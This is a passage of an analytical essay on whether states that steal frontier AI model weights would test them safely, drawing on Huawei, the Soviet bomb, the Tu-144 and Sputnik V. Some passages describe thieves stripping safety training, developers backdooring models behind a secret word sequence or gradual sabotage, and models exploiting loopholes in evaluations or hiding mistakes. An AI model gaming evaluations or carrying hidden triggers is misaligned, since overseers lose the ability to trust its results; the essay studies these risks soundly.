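The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei seems to fit the selection argument well, because an American jury has convicted it of conspiring to steal technology and British inspectors have found serious faults in its software.

The American case against Huawei began in 2018, and in 2020 the U.S. Department of Justice announced a wider indictment that added charges of racketeering and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. On 24 November 2026 a jury in Brooklyn found the company guilty on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026). The jury acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Huawei plans to appeal. NDTV Profit's *Why Was China's Tech Giant Huawei Convicted Of Fraud And Money Laundering* (2026) gives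 the sentencing date as 14 September 2027.

Prosecutors told the jury that Huawei had sold routers containing a competitor's source code, and that a worker had removed a robotic arm from another company's laboratory so that people could photograph and measure it. Head Topics' *US Jury Convicts Huawei on 10 of 12 Counts* reports that they also said Huawei offered bonuses to employees who obtained competitors' secrets. The guilty verdict doesn't establish that all of these accounts are true. Huawei's lawyers called them isolated episodes involving a few of its more than 200,000 employees. They said that much of the material was already public, and that Huawei had recalled the routers sold in the United States when the copying came to light.

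The racketeering charge was the closest the trial came to judging Huawei's character. Prosecutors used it to argue that the company operated illicitly to acquire other companies' technology, and told jurors that its leaders had set the tone. The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering. This means only that the case fell short of the criminal standard, so it isn't evidence of a healthy culture.

The convictions cover several kinds of offence, which is consistent with a disregard for rules in at least part of the company. But stealing designs and misleading banks both helped Huawei grow, and neither required it to accept a greater risk that its own products would fail.

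The British findings concern that risk more directly. In 2010 Huawei opened and paid for a centre in Britain where security-cleared specialists examined its equipment. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the board that oversaw the work. In 2019 the board reported serious and persistent defects in Huawei's software engineering, and said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks to its networks. The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. These conclusions came from people who had examined the software, whereas the indictment contained allegations that prosecutors still had to prove.

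A conviction for theft and a bad engineering report for the same company fit the selection argument, but testing it would require similar reports on other suppliers. Britain set up this arrangement because of worries about Huawei in particular, and had no equivalent centre for its European competitors Ericsson and Nokia, where the same inspectors might have found similar defects. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British network O2, though one breakdown doesn't show that Ericsson's engineering was as bad as Huawei's. If most honest suppliers would also have done badly under such close inspection, Huawei's poor report is only weak evidence that companies that steal do worse engineering.

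American investigators may also have looked harder at Huawei than at other companies. Business Standard's *US judge rules Huawei to face criminal charges over tech theft* (2025) notes that the case began in the year the Department of Justice launched its China Initiative, a programme against alleged Chinese theft of intellectual property. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022, after critics said it amounted to racial profiling. Uneven scrutiny would make it hard to know how many of Huawei's competitors belong in the group of non-thieves, though it wouldn't make the verdict wrong.

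Huawei's competitive position, rather than its disposition, could explain both findings. It was trying to catch up with established competitors, and a company in a hurry might both copy designs and write untidy software. If so, an honest company growing as fast might have had the same software defects.

### When the thief is a state

The research on individuals applies most directly to an insider who copies a model's weights. She breaks her employer's rules and deceives colleagues who trust her, much as the people in Griffin and colleagues' study deceived spouses and clients. But if she sells the weights to a government, her character doesn't predict how safely that government will use them.

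A government hacker, by contrast, is usually obeying orders and acting within his own country's law. He is more like a police officer who runs a red light on the way to an emergency than a driver who parks illegally in a disabled space. Running the light in an emergency doesn't suggest that the officer drives dangerously off duty.

Organisations also sort people by temperament. Weber and colleagues mention that start-ups may look for recruits who love risk. A government could likewise put its boldest recruits into hacking and its most cautious engineers into testing. An observer could then infer nothing about the testers from the hackers' boldness, even if each person's attitude to risk were perfectly stable.

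A personal trait could still matter if the same person controls both decisions. Suppose one ruler approves the theft, sets the deadline for putting the model into use and can dismiss any engineer who objects. His attitude to risk could affect the whole process, as the findings on chief executives suggest. In another country, the intelligence service might steal under standing instructions, while a laboratory under a different ministry tests the model and answers to an independent regulator. In that system, there may be nobody whose attitude to risk affects both the theft and the testing.

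Institutions could create a weaker connection. A government that faces no independent courts may find it easy both to order thefts and to overrule its own safety inspectors. But governments with independent courts spy too, so a theft would be little evidence that a government can overrule its inspectors. An observer could look directly at whether the country's engineers and regulators can delay a project their leaders want.

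## Which safety work a thief has reason to keep and which to drop

Some safety work serves a thief's own interests, whatever the thief's character. Suppose an intelligence service steals a model and wants only to get as much out of it as possible, with no concern for outsiders or foreign law. It would still have reason to keep some of the six activities that make up "safety" and drop others.

| Activity | What a purely selfish thief would do | When it might do otherwise |
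|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | Remove any that get in its way | It wants to stop its own staff from misusing the model |
| Control testing | Keep it, since a disobedient model is a bad tool | It plans to sell or publish the weights and won't run them |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Keep it, to learn what the model can do | It has one narrow use in mind |
| Secure storage | Keep it, since a second thief would end its advantage | It wants everyone to have the model |
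| Staged release | Try the model in a few offices before relying on it | It faces an emergency |
| Reporting of incidents | Report problems internally and tell nobody outside | It shares the model with an ally |

Even a ruthless government would probably keep some misuse safeguards. A ruler who gives the model to 20,000 officials may not want it to help one of them plan a coup. He would replace the developer's limits with his own, and people outside the government would lose whatever protection the old limits gave them.

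The two sides of the debate often have different rows of this table in mind. Thiergart, arguing for better security, warned that whoever steals a model's weights can remove its safety training and use it for any purpose. That is mostly a worry about misuse safeguards. People who reply that no government wants an AI it can't control are talking about control testing. Both could be right about the same thief, such as a government that plans mass surveillance.

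Dropping the misuse safeguards gives a thief more reason to do control testing. Fine-tuning a model to stop it refusing requests may also change its other behavior, and the developer's test results would then not cover the modified model.

### Where self-interest falls short

Having a reason to test doesn't guarantee that a thief will test. Let *p* be the probability, in the thief's opinion, that the model has a serious fault. Let *r* be the probability that testing would lead the thief to find and fix the fault, *H* the total harm the fault would otherwise do, *s* the share of that harm that falls on the thief, and *c* the cost of testing, including delay. A selfish thief tests if

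*p* × *r* × *s* × *H* > *c*

In an invented example, a model has a 5 per cent chance of a fault that would cause harm of 1,000. Testing costs 10 and would fix the fault 60 per cent of the time, so it prevents an expected harm of 30 worldwide. A thief that would suffer half the harm gains 15 from testing, which is more than the cost, so it tests.

If the thief thinks the chance of a fault is only 2 per cent, it values testing at 6 and skips it. A government that dislikes accidents as much as anyone can make this choice if it thinks of a frontier model as ordinary software.

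Testing is also worth only 6 if the thief judges the danger correctly but would suffer just a fifth of the harm. An AI agent that breaks into foreign companies' systems, for example, mostly harms those companies. An honest developer also bears only part of the harm it causes, but its victims can sue it, which raises its share. A foreign intelligence service running a stolen model in secret has little to fear from lawsuits. The argument is weaker for the worst disasters. A country with 1 per cent of the world's population would suffer roughly 1 per cent of the harm from a catastrophe that killed everyone, but its leaders would still regard that as a large loss. If they believed such a catastrophe was possible, self-interest would be enough to make them test.

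Testing can also fail because officials are afraid to report what they find. Suppose a bad result has to pass through four officials to reach someone who can stop the project, and each has an 80 per cent chance of passing it on. The result then gets through only 41 per cent of the time. The chance that testing leads to a repair falls from 60 to about 25 per cent, and the value of testing to a thief that bears half the harm falls from 15 to about 6. A ruler who knew this might not pay for the tests, but one who didn't would pay for them and assume from the lack of bad reports that they had found no problems, which could be worse than having no tests.

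Secretive governments don't always deceive themselves, however. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses economic data on East Germany, whose ruling party treated statistics as propaganda. The figures were reconstructed from confidential internal documents, because Glitz and Meyersson believed that political manipulation usually happened just before publication. Researchers have long disagreed about how reliable East German statistics are. If Glitz and Meyersson are right, the government misled the public while keeping fairly accurate internal records. A similar government might test a stolen model properly and publish nothing. But a bad test result could stop a project that a leader cares about, so officials may have more reason to hide it than to hide a disappointing figure for coal production.

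### What Chinese officials say about losing control

A thief will run control tests out of self-interest only if it believes it could lose control of a model. Officials in China, one of the countries people most often name as a likely thief, have said publicly that they worry about this.

In September 2025, two organisations under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes an appendix that puts loss of control at the top of its principles for trustworthy AI and calls for control systems at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". The framework also suggests circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. It lists more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's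 life, such as keeping logs and being able to return to an earlier version, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In a commentary cited by the state newspaper China Daily (2025), Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival.

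Somebody with those concerns would want control testing. But the framework isn't binding, and a careless government could easily publish one too. Suppose 90 per cent of careful governments and 70 per cent of careless ones would publish one. Publication would then raise a 50 per cent probability that a government is careful to only 56 per cent.

This framework may be slightly better evidence than that, because Sheehan and Singer think its main audience is Chinese. The regulator released it during a national cybersecurity week rather than waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly, and standards bodies had already begun turning the first version into technical standards. Officials have less reason to pretend when instructing their own companies and ministries than when addressing foreign diplomats.

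Sheehan and Singer judge that, in practice, China still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, and that its system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind the American one. China's binding AI rules have mainly covered politically sensitive content. A government could sincerely fear losing control of AI and still lack the specialists to test for that risk. A voluntary framework also doesn't oblige a military laboratory with a stolen model to do anything.

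It is also unclear what Chinese officials mean by losing control. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese writing. According to the glossary, in ordinary Chinese usage it can mean that a machine doesn't work as people intend or that people can no longer direct it. An official worried about malfunctions might order reliability tests without checking whether a model was pursuing aims of its own. Hong's mention of human survival suggests that at least some of the experts mean the more extreme danger.

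Sheehan and Singer point out that for the Communist Party, an AI that escapes human control also escapes the party's control. A government could therefore have a strong selfish reason to do control testing without caring any more about foreigners.

### Testing without the developer's help

Even a thief that wants to do safety work will find some of it harder because it lacks the developer's notes and staff. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a developer catches its model doing this, it can redesign the test, but a thief that uses the original test may trust a misleadingly good score.

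A thief will know least about unreleased models, which are also the most useful to it in a race. Developers often publish reports on a model's behaviour when they release it, so somebody who steals a released model can read about some of its faults. An unreleased model may have no public report and may have been through fewer tests.

An honest developer can invite outside specialists to test a model, but a thief who did so would risk one of them recognising it. Suppose a developer's own team finds 70 per cent of serious faults, and outsiders find half of the rest. Together they miss 15 per cent, while a thief with an equally good team and no outsiders misses 30 per cent. A large state could reduce the difference by setting up a second team of its own, if it had enough qualified people and the second team was free to contradict the first. An honest military programme that kept its models secret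 would have the same difficulty.

The thief may also be in a hurry, because a stolen model loses value as better ones appear. If the model's advantage shrinks steadily to nothing over ten months, a thief that spends the first two months on tests gives up 36 per cent of the total benefit, because the model is worth most in those months. If the decline takes two years, the same delay loses only 16 per cent. Honest developers face this pressure too, but they can start testing before training is finished, while the thief usually has to wait until it has the weights. It could make up some of the lost time by using the model for minor offline tasks during the tests.

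So circumstance alone would probably make a cautious thief test less well than an equally cautious developer.

### What the thief inherits

A thief also gets the benefit of the developer's safety training, because the stolen weights carry its effects. That training might be better than anything the thief could do itself. Suppose a country's own laboratories train models that often ignore instructions or hide mistakes. If its ministries replaced one of those with an equally capable model stolen from a careful developer, they might reduce their risk of an accident. A more capable stolen model could cancel the benefit, because officials would trust it with more important work.

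A stolen model keeps the developer's safety training only while the thief leaves the model mostly alone. A thief who removes a few refusals probably keeps more of the original training than one who retrains the model for a new job. A thief who changes nothing might therefore be safer than one who makes many changes.

The developer's training may also be a poor fit for the thief's uses. The model was trained to serve the developer's customers under the developer's rules, and tested with the developer's monitoring software. A government might give the same model secret orders and access to a power grid, conditions the developer may never have tested. A model that behaved well in customer service could behave differently there.

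The thief inherits the model's faults as well. Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters of the Chinese framework worry about this with open-weight models, because a defect in one model can spread to every system built from it. The drafters' only remedy is to strengthen assessment of such defects, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. A stolen model poses the same problem, and the thief can't ask the original developer to fix it.

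### The Farewell affair

A thief should also consider whether somebody altered the goods before the theft. The best-known example is from the Cold War. In 1970 the KGB set up a directorate to collect Western science and technology. Its collecting officers were known as Line X. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence called "Farewell", gave the French some 4,000 documents on the programme. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that summer.

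The documents included lists of what the Soviets still wanted. Weiss (1996), who worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff, writes in *Duping the Soviets* that he suggested a plan to CIA director William Casey in January 1982. The Americans would supply Line X with some of those items, which would seem genuine when they arrived but fail later. By his account, the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Department carried out the plan with help from American companies. Altered computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, and defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory.

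Weiss also mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, said years later that sabotaged control software caused an enormous pipeline explosion in Siberia in 1982. That story is disputed, and Weiss's article doesn't mention an explosion. Weiss's account also needs some caution, since he was describing the success of his own idea.

Weiss argued that the plan would work even if the Soviets found out about it, because they would then "question and reject everything" that Line X collected. This is the usual argument for expecting thieves to check what they steal. But Weiss says the Soviets never detected the operation. If he is right, his prediction went untested, and the Soviets installed the faulty products despite having a strong selfish interest in avoiding sabotage. This doesn't show that their engineers were careless, because the Americans had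 designed the products to pass an inspection.

Unlike Line X, a government that steals a model today can read Weiss's article on the CIA's website and learn that stolen technology may be sabotaged. It might then test the model thoroughly, or refuse to use it for anything important. Testing can't rule out sabotage. If a developer had trained a model to misbehave only after a secret sequence of ten words, and each word could be any of 10,000, a tester would have 10⁴⁰ sequences to try. A developer could also sabotage a model so that it does slightly worse research without failing outright. Thiergart warned that sabotage of AI systems could be gradual and very hard to detect while still wasting a rival's resources. A suspicious thief would do better to limit what the model can reach and have people check its work, as a careful operator of any untrusted model would.

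How much a thief should suspect sabotage depends on how it got the weights. The Americans put the altered products where Line X would find them, and weights that an unknown insider offers for sale could be a similar trap. Weights copied from the machines that serve a developer's customers are less likely to be sabotaged, because the developer would be running the same sabotaged model. The developer could still have hidden a fault that appears only when the model runs on somebody else's machines.

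### Whether theft displaces a country's own research

A thief that can't ask the developer for help depends on its own experts. A country that often steals might end up with fewer experts, if it gives up research whose results it can steal more cheaply. East Germany is the best place to look for this effect, because we still have a nearly complete database of the technical information its foreign intelligence service collected. The database lists 189,725 items that informants in the West supplied between 1968 and 1989.

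Glitz and Meyersson sorted most of these items into 16 industries and measured each industry's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital. For each industry, they compared the stolen information that arrived in one three-year period with the change in the productivity gap between West and East Germany over the next three years. They allowed for the initial gap and for patent applications in both countries, as a measure of ordinary research.

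Industries that received more stolen information caught up faster, or fell behind more slowly. In the 2017 version of the paper, one standard deviation more information reduced the ratio of West German to East German productivity by nearly 7 per cent over three years. In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 estimate was only about 6 per cent, so the result is sensitive to the method used. Even with the spying, East German industry was only about a third as productive as West German industry in 1989, according to the 2017 figures.

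They also found that theft displaced research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents relative to their output, while the spying had no visible effect on West German patents. The result is somewhat uncertain (*p* = 0.074 in the test that best allows for the small number of industries), but it fits the work of the historian Kristie Macrakis, whom Glitz and Meyersson cite. She argued that East Germany's own innovation suffered as it put more resources into stealing, and that the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson disagree with her conclusion that the programme failed, because they estimate that its benefits to productivity outweighed the lost research.

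Patents don't measure safety work, so this is only indirect evidence about AI. Stolen information was most useful to the industries that were already closest to the West German level. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers in those industries were better able to understand and apply it. Testing an unfamiliar model takes similar expertise. A country that stole one model would lose few, if any, of its experts, but one that relied on theft for ten years might train few people who had built a frontier model and seen how it went wrong. It could also use the money it saved by not training models to test the ones it stole. We can't tell from the East German data which is more likely, because they don't record what the engineers did with the time and money they saved.

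East Germany checked what its spies brought home, but mainly for usefulness. From 1980 its intelligence service graded many items on a five-point scale. Only 2.8 per cent of the graded items were "very valuable", and these seem to account for most of the gain in productivity. When an item was graded after it arrived, grading typically took about four months. If a thief took that long to assess an AI model whose advantage lasted ten months, it would lose 64 per cent of the benefit.

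The East German system also shows how a thief could get some of the knowledge it lacks. Companies gave the intelligence service lists of what they wanted, and the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena had a branch of the secret police on its premises. In November 1986 its director applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and several informants supplied material on it in 1988. An AI laboratory with the same arrangement could ask its government's hackers for the developer's test records as well as the weights.

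## How states that stole technology tested it

East Germany's records list what its spies brought home, but not how carefully engineers tested it. We have better evidence about testing for the Soviet atomic bomb, and some for the Tu-144, a Soviet supersonic airliner, and Sputnik V, a Russian Covid-19 vaccine. For each, we can ask what the state took and why, how it tested the result, who would have suffered from poor testing, and what comparable programmes did without stealing.

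### The Soviet atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who settled in Britain in the 1930s and joined its nuclear weapons research in 1941. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, writes that Fuchs approached the Soviet embassy on his own initiative and always refused payment. From 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory where the United States designed its bombs. By the end of 1945 he had given the Soviets a detailed description of the bomb the Americans had tested that July, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. The United States dropped a bomb of the same design, called Fat Man, on Nagasaki.

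Fuchs wasn't the only source. In *Trinity at Dubna*, Reed and Kramish (1996) describe a reunion of people who had worked on the Soviet project. (Reed, a former Air Force secretary, later told the story of the Siberian pipeline.) They report that Soviet intelligence delivered detailed information on plutonium in 1943 and warned Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, about waste products that build up inside a reactor and can shut it down.

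However, Vladimir Barkovsky, who had directed Soviet scientific espionage, told the reunion that practical know-how was much harder to get. It was almost impossible to steal the details of how the Americans extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel or shaped the metal. So although the Soviets had the design of the bomb, they had to work out for themselves how to do much of the most dangerous factory work.

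#### Copying as the cautious choice

Soviet physicists had an idea for a better bomb than the American one they copied. They began experiments on it in the spring of 1948 and tested it in September 1951. According to Reed and Kramish, it had half the diameter of the copied bomb, two thirds of the weight and twice the explosive power. Copying the American design had slowed work on it.

Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, still thought copying was right. He and the physicist Yuri Smirnov wrote that any other choice for the first test would have been "intolerable and simply flippant", because the American design had already worked. Shamberg gives other reasons. Copying saved about a year, and Stalin, who feared that the Americans would threaten or attack him with atomic bombs, wanted a Soviet bomb as soon as possible. Stalin and his aides also doubted that Soviet scientists could produce an original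 design.

The scientists had personal reasons to avoid failure. Veterans of the project said that Lavrenti Beria, the Soviet official in charge of it, kept a list of those who would get medals if the test succeeded. If it failed, they said, he would have the people at the top of the list shot and send others to prison for up to 25 years. The story comes from people who said they had heard it discussed, and it could have frightened everyone even if there was no list.

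The Soviet Union was certainly racing, so premise 1 of the selection argument holds. Premise 2 fits much less well. Stealing and copying the design was the least risky way to get a working bomb, and the people who chose it did so because they feared failure. An observer who took the theft as evidence that they were generally willing to take risks would have misunderstood them.

#### How they checked the stolen design

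Kurchatov feared that the stolen documents might have been fabricated to mislead Soviet scientists. Shamberg writes that scientists at KB-11, the secret bureau where Khariton worked, did many experiments and calculations before they accepted the information as authentic. They had to do some of the work from scratch anyway, because the documents didn't explain how to detonate the charge.

Only Kurchatov, Khariton and a few others knew that they were copying an American bomb. The other engineers received general instructions and had to justify their own choices of components, and many of them learned the truth only in the 1990s. The secrecy was meant to protect the spies, but it also made the checks more independent. If an engineer who didn't know the American answer reached the same one, that was some evidence that it was right, although Khariton could still steer him towards it. A thief could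 check a stolen AI model in a similar way by withholding the developer's published results from the testers.

From January to August 1949, the Soviet bomb project ran a large programme of tests. The Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested* mentions that these included dropping the bomb's casing and mechanisms from aircraft before the explosion. At the test site in Kazakhstan, engineers surrounded the bomb's tower with houses, a railway bridge, 53 aircraft and more than 1,500 animals. Much of this was to find out what the bomb would do to an enemy, which is closer to testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities than to control testing.

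After the bomb exploded on 29 August, Beria telephoned a physicist who had watched an American test in the Pacific in 1946. He asked whether this explosion looked the same, and whether Kurchatov was bluffing. Beria had threatened to shoot his scientists, so he couldn't easily believe their good news and needed somebody who could compare the explosion with an American one.

The designers may have been thorough partly because they had time. Shamberg writes that they had solved all the design problems by January 1949, but Reed and Kramish report that there wasn't enough plutonium for a bomb until the end of June. Until then, skipping tests wouldn't have produced an explosion any sooner, so the designers' care is weaker evidence than it looks. Somebody who steals a finished AI model and already has the chips to run it can use it without a similar wait.

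#### Who kept the warheads

KB-11 made the first production bombs in 1950. According to Shamberg, it took them apart and stored them on its own site instead of delivering them to the armed forces.

Later, a separate part of the Defence Ministry looked after nuclear munitions. FAS's *12th Main Directorate* describes it as effectively invisible to the public during the Soviet period. Some of this caution has lasted. In *Lock Them Up*, Podvig and Serrat (2017) proposed a treaty to keep all non-strategic nuclear weapons in Europe undeployed in peacetime, and said this would only write current practice into law.

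A bomb stored in pieces is unlikely to go off by accident, and a rebellious general can't use it. Stalin may have cared more about the general than the accident, but either concern gave him a reason to keep control of the bombs. The Soviet leadership accepted some military disadvantage by storing them this way, since it would have had to assemble them before responding to a surprise attack. This counts against the idea that a state that steals a dangerous technology during a race will use it as soon as it can.

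Keeping nuclear weapons out of military hands doesn't distinguish states that stole the technology from states that didn't. In the United States, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the bombs at first, and in 1948 President Truman refused to transfer them to the armed forces. The American and Soviet governments had the same selfish reason to keep the weapons from their own soldiers.

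#### Mayak and the Techa river

The project was much less careful with the people who made its plutonium. They worked at Mayak, a complex in the southern Urals with a reactor, a plant that extracted plutonium from used fuel, and a plant that shaped the metal. Liya Sokhina, who arrived as a young chemist in 1948, told the reunion that after an explosion she had collected plutonium oxide from the rafters with a dust broom, wearing no mask or gloves.

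Reed and Kramish report that in 1949 more than 30 per cent of the people in the reprocessing plant received between 100 and 400 rads. The American limit for workers today is 5 rads a year. A dose of 400 rads received all at once kills about half of people who aren't treated. Spread over months, it does less immediate harm but raises the risk of cancer.

Later medical studies give figures for the whole workforce in sieverts or grays. For gamma rays, 1 sievert or 1 gray equals 100 rads. *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers occupationally exposed* gives an average gamma dose of 0.3 sieverts in 1951, six times today's annual limit, and finds that 17 per cent of the workers received more than 1 sievert in total. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system due to occupational exposure*, a 2026 study of 22,377 workers, gives an average career dose of 0.43 grays.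 That study left out 43 workers who had suffered acute radiation sickness.

The managers may not have understood the danger. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models using Monte Carlo methods* attributes the exposures to "inadequate knowledge of the radioactive materials". This reasonably explains some of the plutonium that workers breathed in, since Mayak didn't test their urine for it systematically until the early 1970s. But it doesn't explain the gamma doses. *Radiation Risks of Leukemia, Lymphoma and Multiple Myeloma Incidence in the Mayak cohort* notes that the complex monitored each worker's external exposure from the beginning, so it was already measuring these doses in 1949 and continued the work.

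Mayak also harmed people outside the complex by releasing radioactive waste into the Techa river, where they got their drinking water, between 1949 and 1956. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents Close to Mayak* reports that 23,500 people lived in 41 villages downstream in 1950, and that about 28,000 residents were exposed in all. Only four inhabited settlements remain on the river in the Chelyabinsk region.

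The Soviet programme checked its design exhaustively and locked up its bombs, but it poisoned its workers and neighbours. A failed test or a stolen warhead would have hurt the leadership, while radiation sickness in the Urals hurt people it could replace or ignore. A selfish government would put this much effort into control and this little into protecting others whether it had stolen the bomb or invented it.

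If the carelessness came from the Soviet Union's position in the race, it should have eased once the country had its own bomb. Average gamma doses at Mayak did fall sharply in the decade after 1951, and the releases into the Techa ended in 1956. However, the managers had also gained experience and better equipment by then, which would have reduced the doses even if their attitude hadn't changed. And in 1957 a tank of waste at Mayak exploded and contaminated a large area.

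#### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project took serious risks too, though it had stolen nothing. In December 1942 its physicists started the world's first reactor under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. In July 1945 they tested the plutonium bomb in New Mexico without warning nearby ranchers, and fallout landed on some of them. Two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after accidents in 1945 and 1946, in experiments they ran by hand with the same ball of plutonium. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors connected with the project injected 18 patients with plutonium, nearly all without informed consent.

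American plutonium workers were nevertheless much safer than those at Mayak. The wartime American limit was 0.1 roentgens a day, or about 30 rads over a working year. Even by that early standard, nearly a third of Mayak's reprocessing workers received at least three times the limit in 1949. *Correction of confidence intervals* also finds that average doses were substantially larger at Mayak than at Hanford, the American plutonium site, and that Mayak workers inhaled far more plutonium than American or British workers doing similar jobs.

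The reactor problem that Soviet spies warned Kurchatov about shows one way the Americans were more careful. They discovered it in 1944, when the first large reactor at Hanford shut itself down. DuPont, the chemical company that built the reactor, had insisted on room for about 500 more fuel tubes than the physicists thought necessary, and the extra fuel was enough to keep it running. Espionage gave the Soviets this operating experience as well as a design, which made a Soviet reactor less likely to fail.

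At least part of the difference between Mayak and Hanford came from how Stalin's government treated people, rather than from theft. It used prisoners to build its nuclear sites, and when their sentences ended at Mayak, it gave them longer ones and sent them to Siberia to maintain secrecy. A government that treats people this way is likely to expose them to dangerous doses of radiation whether or not it stole its designs.

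A fairer comparison is with Soviet projects that relied less on espionage. Reed and Kramish describe how the Soviet Union developed submarine reactors without involving senior navy officials, to avoid a bureaucracy that was "too fussy about safety issues". The results included dozens of onboard fires and radiation illnesses among crews. Reed and Kramish don't attribute these reactors to stolen designs. If the Soviet state neglected its sailors while using its own technology, then the theft of the bomb does little to explain why it neglected the workers at Mayak.

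Reed and Kramish report that the Soviet bomb project set its milestones by dates such as Stalin's birthday rather than by when it would be safe to proceed. These deadlines came from Stalin's fear of the Americans. The plutonium workers would have faced just as much pressure if Fuchs had never spied for the Soviets, and perhaps more, because the designers would have needed another year.

### The Tu-144 airliner

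The Soviet Tu-144 looked so much like Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, that Westerners called it "Concordski". Soviet agents were certainly after Concorde's secrets. In 1965 French police arrested Sergei Pavlov, who ran the Paris office of the Soviet airline Aeroflot, and found that he had plans of Concorde's brakes, landing gear and airframe. More recently, the historian Calder Walton found evidence, in papers that a KGB archivist brought to the West, that an engineer at British European Airways passed on about 90,000 pages of classified documents in the 1970s.

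Even if that allegation is true, those pages arrived after the Tu-144 first flew in December 1968, so they could have helped with later versions but not with the original design. The aircraft also differed from Concorde in important ways, including the shape of its wing and, on the production version, a pair of small retractable wings behind the cockpit. It is hard to say how much of the Tu-144 came from stolen documents, but it wasn't a copy in the way the first Soviet bomb was.

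How much testing the designers needed depended partly on whether they copied a whole aircraft or only parts of it. An engineer who copies a whole aircraft can learn from the original's test flights, but one who puts its landing gear under a different aircraft still has to find out how the combination behaves.

The Soviet government wanted the Tu-144 quickly and, as with the bomb, politics seems to have set the schedule. In 1963 the government approved a plan to build five flying prototypes within four years, the first in 1966. The first prototype flew two years late, on the last day of 1968, two months before Concorde. Aeroflot began passenger flights on 1 November 1977, six days before the sixtieth anniversary of the October Revolution.

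#### What the crashes show about haste

On 3 June 1973, a Tu-144 stalled during a display at the Paris Air Show and broke up as the crew tried to recover. The crash killed all six crew members and eight people on the ground, and injured 60 others.

French and Soviet investigators could explain how the aircraft broke up, but not why the crew had lost control. They considered whether the pilot had swerved to avoid a French military jet that was photographing the display, and whether a camera in the cockpit had got in the way of the controls. Others have since blamed last-minute changes to the flight controls, or an attempt to outdo Concorde, which had also flown that day. Hurried testing probably played a part if the changes to the controls were responsible, but if the pilot was only showing off, the accident is weak evidence of how well engineers had tested the aircraft.

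The Tu-144's time in service is better evidence of haste. Aeroflot flew passengers on it only 55 times, over seven months. In May 1978, an improved version leaked fuel and caught fire on a test flight. It crash-landed near Moscow, killing two flight engineers, and the authorities ended the passenger flights soon afterwards.

That accident counts partly in the programme's favour, because a test crew found the fault before the new version had carried any passengers. But an aircraft with so many problems shouldn't have been carrying passengers. In the late 1970s the Soviets asked British companies for help with its engine controls, whereas an airline that had bought Concorde could have asked the manufacturer. The British government blocked the help because the technology could also be used in bombers.

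Concorde had about 5,000 hours of test flying before it began carrying passengers in January 1976, and it stayed in service until 2003. Concorde is only one comparison, so it is limited evidence that theft goes with poor testing. The British company de Havilland, which stole nothing, put the world's first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in 1952. In early 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, killing 56 people, because of metal fatigue that the company's tests had missed. De Havilland was ahead of its competitors at the time, so neither theft nor being behind explains its mistake.

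The Soviet government set an unrealistic schedule, and its engineers and agents then looked for ways to meet it, including stealing Concorde's secrets and putting an unfinished aircraft into service. If the schedule caused both the theft and the poor testing, an observer who knew the schedule could have predicted the trouble without knowing about the spies.

### Covid-19 vaccines in 2020

On 16 July 2020 the British, American and Canadian governments accused Russian intelligence of trying to steal vaccine research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in *APT29 targets COVID-19 vaccine development* (2020) that a hacking group called APT29 had been targeting organisations in all three countries throughout the year. The agency thought it "highly likely" that the group wanted information on how to develop and test vaccines. Russia called the accusations "groundless" (Ritchie and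 Hazlewood, 2020).

The United States believed the hackers wanted to speed up Russia's own vaccine, not to sabotage anyone else's, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets* (2020). Officials also suggested that the attacks had not been very successful.

Less than four weeks later, on 11 August, President Putin announced that Russia had approved Sputnik V, a vaccine from the Gamaleya Institute in Moscow. No evidence has established that it was built on stolen work. It uses two human adenoviruses to carry a coronavirus gene into the body, while the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine uses a chimpanzee virus. The institute had worked on adenovirus vaccines for other diseases before the pandemic. Stolen trial data could still have helped the institute, but nobody has shown that it had any.

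The case is useful even if the hackers got nothing, because any connection between the hacking and Russia's haste would then have to come from disposition or position rather than circumstance.

#### How Russia tested Sputnik V

*SARS-CoV-2 vaccines strategies* reports that when the vaccine was approved, the Gamaleya Institute had tested it in two small trials with 38 people each. The institute published the results three weeks after the approval. The large trial, which would compare thousands of vaccinated people with a placebo group, began on 7 September, according to *The Current Status and Challenges in the Development of Vaccines and Drugs*.

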